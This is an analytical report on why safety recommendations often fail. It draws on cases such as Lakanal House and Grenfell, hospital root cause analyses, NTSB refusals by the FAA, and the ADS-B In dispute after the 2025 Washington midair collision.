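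Recipients may also make lasting changes largely for reasons other than the recommendation. Three of the 13 recipients in the 2007 audit said they would have made the changes without the board. Only one said it kept them partly because the board's report was persuasive. The EPA Office of Inspector General also reported complaints from recipients that the board often recommended things they had already planned or finished.

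### Do accidents become rarer?

None of the three CSB surveys measured accidents. The first took about 100 hours of staff time and, in the CSB's judgement, yielded "little information of value with regard to prevention of hazards" nationally. CSB staff proposed comparing refineries before and after the board's major recommendations, but the next two surveys asked recipients much the same questions and, according to both reports, were not designed to measure impact. The board also lacked reliable figures on how often chemical accidents happened. Its staff compiled their list of incidents from news coverage, which the CSB described as often inaccurate.

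Better records would help with frequent events such as small leaks and fires, but less with disasters, which are too rare to count in this way. Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes at random, on average once every 20 years. The chance of a decade without one is e^(−10/20), or 61 percent, even if nobody changes anything. For that chance to fall below 5 percent, a common statistical threshold, the quiet period would have to last about 60 years. The absence of a second Piper Alpha since 1988 is encouraging, but it is weak evidence by itself that the reforms worked.

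Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the effect of a recommendation. Boards make recommendations after serious accidents, often in an unusually bad year, and the following years tend to be better anyway. Companies may replace equipment or cut production in the same period, which could also reduce accidents. A convincing study would compare sites that made the recommended change with similar sites that did not.

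For some engineering changes, the design is part of the evidence that the hazard has been reduced. It is clear why a second lock makes the DHC-3's actuator safer, even without crash statistics, but a revised maintenance manual does not provide the same assurance.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

Much of the argument about whether recommendations save lives relies on pairs of disasters in which the first led to good advice that had achieved nothing by the time of the second. Grenfell Tower is the best-documented British example.

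On July 3, 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. It spread up the outside of the building, and falling debris started fires on lower floors. The housing department asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE) to find out whether the building regulations or the official guidance were at fault. An official stopped the site visits after 25 days, before BRE had begun to review the guidance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* calls this premature and unreasonable. Later that year, BRE tested wall panels from the building for the police and the fire brigade, and the panels burned so badly that staff feared for their equipment.

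The inquests ended in March 2013. In *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*, the coroner (Kirkham, 2013) asked the housing secretary, Eric Pickles, to review Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. She called it "a most difficult document to use" and wanted it to be clear about fire spreading over outside walls. She also asked the government to encourage landlords to consider adding sprinklers to existing towers. She asked it to consider requiring that building information for fire crews be kept at or near each tower.

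Pickles (2013) replied after 53 days, within the 56-day legal limit, so any tally of responses to coroners would count the reply as a success. He promised a new edition of the guidance in 2016/17. He refused to require the information boxes, calling such a rule "unnecessary and disproportionate", and pointed out that officials had recently written to social landlords about sprinklers.

Little came of this before the Grenfell fire:

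- **The guidance:** officials delayed the review and merged it with other projects. It had barely begun by June 2017, according to Inside Housing's *Former minister admits 'scepticism' over Lakanal recommendations*. The minister responsible for building regulations from late 2013 to 2015 said he had never read the coroner's letter, as the trade body FIA's *Minister responsible for implementing Lakanal fire recommendations never read them* (2022) reports.
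- **Sprinklers:** the government had done roughly what the coroner asked, which was to encourage landlords. Yet only 18 of the 2,952 council towers in a 2015 survey by Inside Housing had them.
- **Information boxes:** the Grenfell inquiry had to make the recommendation again, according to Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as 'disproportionate' in 2013 repeated in Grenfell Tower Inquiry*.

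The government later told the House of Lords that it had "considered and acted on" the coroner's recommendations, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. It cited clarified guidance that came out after the Grenfell fire.

It is less certain that earlier action would have prevented that fire. Witnesses told a House of Lords committee that Grenfell "might never have happened" if the government had made the changes, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes being repeated* (2024). The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found only that the government could and should have learned lessons from Lakanal House that "might have improved the robustness and clarity of the regulatory regime" before the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower. It acknowledged that some features of the Lakanal fire were not directly relevant to Grenfell.

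Builders finished the refurbishment that covered Grenfell Tower in combustible cladding in mid-2016. Even if officials had published new guidance in 2016/17 as promised, it would probably have come too late to affect that work. A review of only the guidance on outside walls, which was all the coroner had asked for, would have been faster. In their written advice to the junior minister, officials proposed a full review and did not offer the narrower one as an option.

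A rewrite that made the guidance easier to read could still have left the hazard in place if it kept Class 0, the guidance's standard for how a surface behaves in a fire. The Lakanal jury found that the panels failed to meet Class 0, but also that panels meeting it would not have stopped the fire from spreading to a second flat. Officials had known since tests in 2001 that some products with Class 0 surfaces burned very badly.

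Still, a clear prohibition might well have changed the choice of material, because the construction industry was confused about whether the guidance allowed cladding like Grenfell's on tall buildings. There is strong evidence that the government missed an opportunity. It is plausible that taking it would have saved Grenfell Tower, but only if officials had worked faster than they had promised and fixed the standard as well as the wording of the guidance, and builders had then complied.

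### Bristol and Mid Staffordshire

The other often-cited pair of cases comes from the health service. In 2001 a public inquiry reported on the deaths of children after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A later inquiry investigated poor care and patient deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. Witnesses told the same Lords committee that the later deaths "may have been less likely to occur" if the health service had implemented the Bristol recommendations.

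This claim is much harder to test than the one about Grenfell. The UK Parliament summary does not identify the recommendations concerned, which of them the government accepted, or what hospitals did about them. The failures also happened in different kinds of care, so any link would have to involve something general, such as how hospitals monitor deaths or treat staff who complain. Such a lapse could well have mattered in Mid Staffordshire, but showing that it did would require naming the Bristol recommendation, establishing whether the Mid Staffordshire hospitals had followed it, and explaining which deaths it could have prevented.

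## What is wrong with the recommendations themselves?

Carrying out a poor recommendation in full can leave people no safer. The safety researcher Carl Macrae has identified eight common problems with recommendations in healthcare, which Patient Safety Learning's *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* (2025) summarises. The table groups these problems by how they cause harm.

| What goes wrong | Macrae's names for the problems |
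|---|---|
| Recipients get more recommendations than they can handle, from bodies that take no account of each other's work | Abundance, integration |
| Investigators rely on weak analysis, or make the recommendation too vague or too narrow | Rigour, specificity |
| Investigators dictate a fix, so recipients tick a box instead of studying the risk and getting better at managing it themselves | Improvement, management, compliance |
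| Nobody is clearly responsible for making the change or checking that it worked | Accountability |

The remedies can conflict. An exact instruction helps with accountability because it is easier to check than a general one, but it leaves the recipient less room to find a better solution.

### Too many recommendations, most without a price

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's healthcare investigation board, discussed the problem with other national health bodies and hospitals for about 18 months. Hospitals and other providers said they were "swamped" by the number of recommendations, according to HSSIB's *Recommendations but no action* (2024). Some had received hundreds and did not know where to start. NHS England's register of national recommendations on maternity and newborn care alone holds 708.

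Some recommendations duplicated or contradicted others, partly because national bodies often review related areas of care without knowing about each other's work. The 2022 investigation of maternity services in East Kent had already recognised that anything it added might repeat or contradict earlier advice.

Hospitals also find it hard to reject a recommendation, even one that is irrelevant to their patients and may draw money away from them, because rejecting something labelled as a safety improvement can look defensive. No hospital can implement every recommendation, so each has to choose, usually without knowing what the changes would cost. HSSIB found that most recommendations come without a costing, and it does no cost-benefit analysis of its own recommendations.

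As a result, hospitals tend to act on recommendations that fit existing funding or a current political priority. Martha's Rule, which gives patients and families a way to get an urgent review from a different medical team, came with money and political support. It may well deserve them, but hospitals cannot judge from funding and political support which of the hundreds of other recommendations would protect the most patients.

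These findings come from workshops and discussions. The group did not count how many recommendations overlapped or lacked a cost estimate, so "most" is the judgement of people who make and receive recommendations.

HSSIB also describes a case that fits Macrae's accountability problem. After the death of a 22-month-old boy, a coroner sent a report to six national bodies. All six replied, as the law required, but the family found the replies generic and felt that the bodies were passing responsibility to one another.

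### Prescribing a fix or stating an outcome

Britain's AAIB told HSSIB's group that in the 1980s and 1990s it produced hundreds of recommendations, many of them quite direct about the action it expected. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants and leaves the solution to the recipient, who is often in the best position to find one. It also no longer repeats rejected recommendations unless it has further evidence.

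This change makes sense because recipients know their own equipment, staff and budgets, and may already have tried the obvious fix. Kenmore Air, for example, had its own fix for the DHC-3 before the NTSB's final report came out. One hospital trust told the group that its internal investigators sometimes wrote recommendations alone, and that the team responsible for carrying them out could find them impractical.

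The argument for prescribing a fix is that vague recommendations are easy to close. NHS England could answer Robert Francis's call for a culture of speaking up by issuing guides, and nobody could say exactly what would have counted as failure. The NTSB asked for something specific, a second lock on the DHC-3, so it was clear that Transport Canada fell short when it left the lock optional. If the NTSB had asked only for a lower risk of the actuator coming apart, Transport Canada's repeated inspections might have been enough to close the recommendation.

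Leaving the solution open also makes a recommendation harder to cost. HSSIB says so few recommendations are costed partly because, when there are several ways to reach an outcome, the body asking for it doesn't know which one to cost.

A board can avoid much of this conflict by stating exactly what outcome it wants. For example, it could replace the vague "reduce the risk of actuator failure" with "ensure that no single missing part can let the actuator come apart". Engineers could still choose the design, but an inspection programme would not satisfy the recommendation. A board can also name a fix and accept a substitute, as the NTSB does when it closes a recommendation as "acceptable alternate action".

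The AAIB's account does not show that recipients act more often under the new approach. Its published marks would not show this either, because they rate recipients' replies rather than their actions. The rule against repetition reduces the number of recommendations, but it may also reduce pressure on recipients. The FAA required charter operators to have safety management systems only after the NTSB had repeated its request seven times. Under the AAIB's rule, a board could still repeat a recommendation after another accident if that accident supplied new evidence.

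### Strong and weak actions

Even a clear and affordable recommendation may achieve little if it relies on people to remember something. Hospital safety teams use the action hierarchy to rank proposed fixes by how likely they are to work and to last. Its categories came from the patient safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*. The examples below come from Australian hospital investigations. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) graded them in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, using an adapted version of the department's criteria.

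| Grade | How the fix works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Changes equipment or systems, so that safety depends less on what people do | Alter the electronic record so that only senior doctors can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call |
| Medium | Changes policies, guidelines or working practices | Review the programme of team safety meetings so that they are structured and more likely to identify risks |
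| Weak | Relies on people to behave differently | Share what investigators learned with the department concerned |

Strong actions don't have to involve software. An example in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* is replacing the revolving doors at a hospital's main entrance with powered sliding or swinging doors, so that fewer patients fall.

Training is a weak action partly because many errors are slips, which experienced people make when they are working from habit. They already know the rule, so teaching it again changes little. Weak actions can still be useful, since staff need training on new equipment and a reminder can help until a stronger fix is ready. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises hospitals to find at least one strong or medium action for every cause.

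Most hospital investigations don't produce a strong recommendation. A root cause analysis is a structured review that looks for the underlying causes of an incident and proposes fixes. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded every recommendation from the root cause analyses that public health services in Victoria, Australia, carried out after their most serious incidents over about five years. Bowditch and colleagues later graded a random sample of investigations from Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland.

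| Study | Period | Investigations | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak | Investigations with at least one strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 2010–2015 | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% | 27% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 300 | 1,006 | 6% | 51% | 43% | 20% |

The samples differ too much to show a decline, but there is no sign of improvement. The later study's percentages are based on 1,314 separate gradings because some recommendations contained more than one kind of action.

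Sources also differ on which recommendations count as medium and which as weak. Bowditch and colleagues graded reviews and improvements of existing policies as medium, and these made up 250 of the 1,314 gradings. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, lists policy revisions among the weaker solutions in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*. Counting those 250 as weak would raise the weak share from 43 to about 62 percent. The strong share would stay at 6 percent, so it is the more reliable figure.

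*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017), an American study, sorted fixes by type instead of grading them. It covered 302 root cause analyses from one large teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Review teams proposed 499 solutions in 106 of them. (The abstract gives 731, but the study's percentages fit 499.) Training made up 20 percent of the solutions, changes to work processes 19.6 percent, and reminders of existing policy 15.2 percent. Changes to the physical environment or to computer systems together made up just over 9 percent.

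The same hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, and these kept occurring throughout the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that incidents recurred because the solutions were weak. This is plausible, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases is roughly one in 11,000 operations. With events this rare and no comparison hospital, the benefit of even a fairly effective fix would have been hard to detect.

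Researchers know much more about how many recommendations are weak than about how much harm their weakness does. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of recommendations from local healthcare investigations and found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of the studies, managers rated 84 percent of 277 completed actions as having made things "better" or "much better", but they were judging changes in their own organisations.

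The ranking may also suit some industries better than others. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of 42 safety measures that clinical teams planned in four British hospitals, questions whether the ranking applies to healthcare. Much hospital work consists of talking to and watching over people, so there may be no machine to redesign.

### How investigators end up with weak recommendations

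Recommendations go wrong partly because of the investigators' accident model, which is their set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals, found that all of them treated accidents as complex chains of cause and effect, and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model they use. Each cause then tends to become a specific problem to fix. If the model directs attention to the last person who could have prevented the accident, investigators are likely to recommend retraining that person.

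Three investigations of a death at a Swedish university hospital in 2010 show how this might work in practice. The patient was recovering from heart valve surgery when her intensive care unit ran short of beds, and doctors moved her to another unit for the night. A nurse later found her lifeless. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares the reports by the hospital, the health regulator and the national accident investigation authority.

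The hospital spent four months on a 14-page report, and the accident authority spent 33 months on an 81-page one. Each report named four causes, three of which were essentially the same: a poor handover, no clear routine for patients placed in another unit, and problems with how staff used the heart monitor. All the causes in both reports fell within the roughly six hours between the patient's move and her death. The regulator, which mainly checked the hospital's investigation, gave much the same account.

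None of the three addressed why Swedish hospitals so often run short of intensive care beds. The accident authority knew of 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and noted that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. Yet none of the reports examined how the staff and the monitor worked together.

The investigators may have named the same causes because those were the main ones, and the hospital's report probably influenced the later two, so their agreement doesn't prove that a shared model misled them. But 17 reports over about seven years suggest a problem that went well beyond one badly handled night.

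Bowditch and colleagues found a similar focus on individuals in Australian investigations. Of the contributing factors in their sample, 47 percent concerned the people involved, including patients and care teams, and 19 percent concerned organisational matters. In 32 of the 300 investigations, every factor concerned people. Yet in almost every report, the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, which means looking at how people, equipment and organisations interact. Bowditch and colleagues conclude that the focus on individuals leads to weaker recommendations, but they did not test whether the investigations with that focus produced weaker recommendations than the others.

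Some investigators find a cause and then recommend something that barely addresses it, which is an example of Macrae's rigour problem. *Our first review*, an evaluation of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. One cause was unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators did not explain what was unclear, and they recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

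Practical constraints also shape recommendations. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different industries. Many stopped their analysis at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which they could see a practical remedy. Hutchinson's summary of the study lists other stopping points, such as going three steps back from the accident or having about five fixes.

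The investigators were short of time and money, and had trouble reaching people outside their own companies. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made management's part in an accident harder to examine. Some investigations simply endorsed fixes that the organisation was already considering, and several recipients made the same complaint about the CSB in the 2007 audit. None of the 22 investigators blamed poor investigation methods, so a better manual alone would probably not solve the problem.

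An investigator with a deadline can sensibly stop at a practical remedy. But if every investigator does so, causes that are expensive or difficult to fix go unrecorded, and people with the money or authority to deal with them may never hear about them. National boards also have to decide where to stop. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) compares boards in several countries and describes this choice as arbitrary.

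### Rewriting a weak recommendation

One case in Kellogg and colleagues involved a surgical sponge left inside a patient. Operating staff count sponges by hand to prevent this. The review team decided that the hospital's "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and identified human error as a factor. It proposed that the hospital "re-emphasise policy and procedures" at two meetings, which the hospital could do by adding an item to each agenda.

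The prices, targets, and numbers of scanners and operations in the version below are invented for illustration. Investigators could replace them with real figures from their own investigation.

| Element | Rewritten recommendation |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A hand count is wrong, nobody notices, and a sponge stays inside the patient |
| Recipient | The hospital's chief operating officer, who controls the equipment budget |
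| Outcome | Before closing a patient's chest or abdomen, the surgical team confirms by a second method, independent of the hand count, that no sponge remains |
| Suggested means | Sponges with electronic tags and a scanner, or any other method that meets the same test |
| Cost | $200,000 for 20 scanners, plus $10 per operation for tagged sponges, or $100,000 a year for 10,000 operations |
| Deadline | Every operating room within nine months |
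| Evidence of action | Monthly audits find a recorded check in at least 98 percent of these operations, and continue for 18 months |
| Evidence of effect | The number of sponges left in patients, and the number the second check finds after the hand count appeared correct |

If the scanners last five years, they cost $200,000 + 5 × $100,000 = $700,000 in total, or $140,000 a year. The hospital had about three cases of objects left in patients each year. If the new check prevented two of them a year, it would cost $70,000 per case prevented. If it prevented only one every two years, it would cost $280,000 per case. The chief operating officer can compare these amounts with the cost of repeat surgery and legal claims, and with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

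The rewritten recommendation includes two kinds of evidence because a hospital can complete an action that doesn't work. The Joint Commission distinguishes process measures, which confirm that the hospital has made the change, from outcome measures, which show whether the change was effective. With only about three cases a year, the hospital would need years to see a clear fall. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can provide information sooner. Each sponge that the scanner finds after an apparently correct count is a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* puts near misses at 10 to 300 times as frequent as the harmful events they precede.

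*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, an American association of healthcare risk managers, advises hospitals to meet within 60 days of the final review meeting to follow up on each fix, and later to confirm that staff have kept to it for 12 to 18 months. The long audit period guards against staff gradually abandoning the fix.

NHS England's checklist for writing recommendations, which HSSIB reproduces, also covers funding, side effects and earlier recommendations. A recommendation that needs new money should go to whoever controls the funding, so this one goes to an executive and not to the operating staff. Investigators should also look for side effects. Staff who trust the scanner might count less carefully, so the hand count has to stay. The hospital had reviewed similar cases before, so the investigators should find out what happened to the earlier recommendations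 before adding another.

The new version can still fail, because someone has to use the scanner and respond to what it finds. It is also easier to reject than an agenda item, because an executive may well object to spending $140,000 a year.

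## Why do recipients refuse or delay?

A recipient that rejects a recommendation usually gives a reason, but it may not be the main one, because "we have already dealt with this" is easier to write to a safety board than "this would cost too much". A recipient that delays may never have to give a reason.

### Seven refusals from 2025

Each year the NTSB must explain to Congress why it closed any recommendations to the Department of Transportation or the Coast Guard as unacceptable. In 2025 there were seven, six of them addressed to the FAA.

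| Recommendation | What the board asked for | How the recipient answered |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-29 | Define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" so that the terms cover only genuine work flights | Its 2019 guidance deals with the problem, and judging each kind of flight itself is better for safety |
| A-19-30 | Tell inspectors how to spot hazards in flights that are exempt from the stricter commercial rules | A 2024 rule on safety management systems, with guidance still in preparation, is enough |
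| A-19-31 | Put all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of standards | The same rule and guidance are enough |
| A-21-47 | Make designers of future airliners assess the antiskid brake system, including the risk that mechanics cross its wires | It could not discuss the matter while it was writing a rule |
| A-21-49 | Remind inspectors how to watch airlines in upheaval, such as a merger or bankruptcy | A bulletin to all staff had described the accident |
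| A-21-50 | Create a formal handover for inspectors who take over such an airline | Existing tools and guidance are enough |
| M-12-9 | Bring the Coast Guard's post-accident testing of its civilian staff into line with an existing federal rule | Its updated policies meet the intent |

None of the answers mentions cost. In six of the seven, the recipient said it had already done enough.

Two of those six answers are weak because the recipient had done something similar to what the board asked and treated it as the same thing. The FAA sent its bulletin before the board had made the recommendation, and the bulletin left out the guidance that the board wanted inspectors to read. The Coast Guard's policy allowed drug tests but not alcohol tests for the civilians who direct ship traffic.

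The dispute about aerial photography looks more like an honest disagreement. Photography flights are exempt from the stricter commercial rules, and the board feared that operators would use the exemption to carry paying passengers with less oversight. The FAA replied that it needed discretion to judge many kinds of activity, and that its data showed the approach was working. A fixed definition of aerial photography can also fail, because operators can design a flight to fit the wording. But the FAA's approach depends on inspectors recognising when a photography flight is really a tour, and the board found that inspectors still lacked guidance on the hazards of these flights.

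Seven refusals are too few to show how common each reason is, and they are unusual cases because the board had given up on persuading the recipient. "Existing practice is enough" can also be a judgement about cost, if the recipient accepts that a gap exists but thinks it too small to justify the work.

### Cost-benefit tests and industry opposition

US regulators normally have to estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule before they impose it. The NTSB doesn't have to do this before making a recommendation, so a regulator may reject a proposal that would clearly make people safer.

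An example is the FAA's rule on ADS-B, a system that lets aircraft share their positions. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows pilots nearby traffic. The rule, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010), required aircraft in the busiest airspace to have ADS-B Out from 2020, but did not require ADS-B In.

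The FAA expected even ADS-B Out to cost private flying at least six times as much as it returned. AVweb's *FAA Final Rule on ADS-B* reproduces the agency's estimate that equipping private aircraft from 2012 to 2035 would cost between $1.2 billion and $4.5 billion and bring their owners at most $200 million in benefits. The FAA imposed the rule anyway. The benefits it counted for the rule as a whole included savings in fuel and time and lower carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A safety device without such additional benefits has to pass a cost-benefit test on the deaths, injuries and damage it would prevent alone.

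The people who would pay for a rule also tend to be easier to organise than those it would protect. Aircraft owners know what a new receiver would cost them, but the passengers it would save can't be identified in advance. Two associations of private pilots and aircraft owners were among those who raised concerns about the ADS-B Out proposal. In 2011 an FAA advisory committee recommended more testing of ADS-B In. According to AOPA, one of those associations, the committee wanted the agency to show users that the benefits were achievable "in a cost-effective manner".

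Such opposition is partly self-interest, but it can also contain information that a board lacks. For example, an equipment maker told AOPA that certified products generally take a few years to reach the market after a new standard comes out. Members of an industry also don't always agree. The largest US pilots' union supports requiring ADS-B In, and American Airlines has installed it in more than 300 Airbus A321s.

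### Slow rulemaking and competing priorities

A US regulator usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them before issuing the final rule. A recommendation can fail during this process, as the antiskid recommendation, A-21-47, did. The NTSB made it in 2021 and told the FAA in March 2023 that the proposed rule would not satisfy the recommendation. The FAA replied that government guidance on private contacts during rulemaking prevented it from discussing the board's comments by letter. It published the final rule in August 2024, three months later than planned, without addressing the board's concerns.

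Recipients can also delay indefinitely. In 2008, a sugar dust explosion killed workers at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia. Fine dust from sugar, wood or metal can explode if it ignites while hanging in the air. By February 2012, recipients had carried out all but one of the CSB's recommendations from the case, according to Safety+Health's *CSB gives status report on recommendations; notes lack of combustible dust standard* (2012). The exception was the board's call for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, to issue a national standard for combustible dust.

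Although the CSB had recently repeated that request, OSHA moved the standard to the "long-term actions" part of its agenda. That part is for rules on which an agency expects to take no formal step within a year. OSHA could do this without rejecting the standard or arguing that dust was safe. We can't tell from the move whether OSHA doubted the benefits or had more urgent rules to write.

Only one of the Imperial Sugar recommendations required OSHA to write a rule for every general industry workplace where dust can explode. Such a rule has to suit sugar refineries, sawmills and metal shops, and all of their owners can object. It would also protect far more people than changes at one company, so the hardest recommendation to carry out may have been the most valuable.

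Sometimes a recipient accepts a measure but not as much of it as the investigators want. After a propane explosion at a West Virginia convenience store in 2007, the CSB wanted all emergency medical staff in the state to take refresher training on hazardous materials every year. The state continued to require it every two years. Annual training would probably help staff remember more, but it would take time that they could spend practising for more common emergencies. A board that investigates one explosion is poorly placed to compare those benefits.

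### Lack of legal authority

Some recipients lack the legal power to do what a board asks. After a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked the county's emergency management agency to update its plans. One problem was getting the list of a train's cars and cargo to the incident commanders. The agency had no power under Ohio law to make other emergency services comply, but its new plan recommends giving the commanders any list the agency itself obtains at once. The NTSB judged the recommendation fully implemented.

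A recipient that lacks the authority to act may also be able to ask for it. In M-12-9, the NTSB told the Coast Guard to seek legislation if it needed new authority to test its civilian staff. Lack of authority is therefore a good reason to delay, but a weaker reason never to act.

### Midair collisions, 1969 to 2024

Nearly all of these reasons played a part in the long dispute over midair collisions. In 1969 an Allegheny Airlines jet and a small Piper aircraft collided near Shelbyville, Indiana, killing 83 people. The NTSB held a hearing and made 14 recommendations. In one, it asked the FAA to "expeditiously develop and implement a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft".

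Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, told senators that the FAA brought in the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) only after another two decades and an order from Congress (NTSB, 2026). TCAS warns pilots about nearby aircraft and can instruct them to climb or descend, but it is less useful close to the ground, where aircraft intentionally fly near one another.

Without a warning system, pilots rely on "see and avoid". They have to spot the other aircraft, realise it is on a collision course, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out, sometimes within seconds. In February 2008, while the FAA was preparing its ADS-B Out rule, the NTSB urged it to adopt ADS-B In as well. The board argued that this would immediately improve safety, especially around airports. The FAA's 2010 rule did not include ADS-B In.

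In 2019 two air tour planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people and injuring ten. Two years later the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B Out and In, with traffic warnings, on all charter and commuter aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traced the correspondence that followed. The FAA first agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety", but preferred to encourage operators to install them voluntarily because a rule could take several years. The board objected in 2022. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA replied that its existing requirements "adequately address the needs of aviation safety" and that it would not add to them. It repeated this position in 2024.

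### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter's route passed only 75 feet below the jet's approach path. The FAA was supposed to review such routes every year but could not produce evidence that it had.

The Army crew was on a training flight with ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons. The equipment would not have worked anyway, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Neither aircraft had a full ADS-B In installation.

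The NTSB simulated how an ADS-B-based warning system would have performed. The jet's crew would have heard alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, each giving the helicopter's direction and distance, according to an NTSB news release (2026). They actually had 19.5 seconds' warning. The helicopter's crew, who had no warning, would have had 48 seconds.

Homendy has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision. The simulation makes this plausible, but it measured only how much warning the crews would have had. They would still have had to find the right lights at night over a city and react correctly.

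The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly so close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airliners. The agency had also failed to review its data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. In March 2025, before finishing its investigation, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, adopted in January 2026, made 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army.

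### How the FAA answered

The Air Current reports that the FAA's formal responses appeared on May 18, 2026, the last day of the 90-day reply window. The FAA said it had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. It had stopped controllers in most controlled airspace from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight. It had also checked its helicopter charts for ten areas and was telling local facilities about the errors.

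In many other answers, the FAA said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" the proposal. It put off deciding the number of landings per hour at the airport until after an analysis in 2027. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still warning of risks there and called for a full assessment of the airport's capacity. The board also wanted objective criteria for grading control towers, since a tower's grade affects controllers' pay and therefore how well it keeps staff. The FAA deferred to its existing process for bargaining with employees.

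The FAA wrote that it "will initiate rulemaking to address equipage and other operating requirements" for ADS-B In, and that legislation in Congress could determine the timing or approach. It gave no date and did not commit to making ADS-B In compulsory, although its reply sounds like acceptance.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The board said the agency had not indicated whether it intended to require ADS-B In. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had told Reuters in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. So the FAA could not blame the delay on a lack of legal authority. Waiting may still have been sensible, because a new law could have forced it to rewrite a half-finished rule. But it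 also meant that the FAA and Congress were each waiting, at least in part, for the other.

The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations, or at least with their intent, and disagreed with one about the structure of its safety organisation.

### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

Congress had two bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act focused on ADS-B and on military aircraft that flew without broadcasting their position. Senators passed it unanimously in December 2025, and its lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, said the White House supported it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passage of ROTOR Act a Key Step for Aviation Safety*. The House's ALERT Act was meant to cover more of the NTSB's recommendations, but its first version did not require ADS-B In as widely as the board wanted.

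The Pentagon supported ROTOR in December but withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks" (Khaleej Times, *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support*). A spokesman said the Senate had left out several changes the two sides had discussed (MeriTalk). Supporters replied that the bill already contained wording the Pentagon had requested and protections for classified flights (Washington Examiner, *House fails to pass ROTOR Act after Pentagon raises late objections*).

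According to Vasile's *House Votes Down ROTOR Act*, some House Republicans also preferred the less strict ALERT Act. The House voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act, one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under the fast-track procedure.

Two days later the NTSB published a letter saying its members would not support the ALERT Act as written. House leaders then worked with the board on a new text. In March the board said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the required actions, once complete, would address its recommendations. The House passed the revised bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

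Congress then left for its August recess without reconciling the two chambers' bills. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*, complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". Negotiators announced a deal on civil aircraft on November 17, but the military provisions remained in dispute, according to Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

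They settled those on December 7, 2026, and kept the name ROTOR. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, describes the main terms:

- **ADS-B In:** every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by December 31, 2031. Larger aircraft would need systems built into the cockpit.
- **Military flights:** the armed forces could no longer switch off ADS-B Out on routine or proficiency flights, or when carrying other federal officials. Special missions would keep an exemption.
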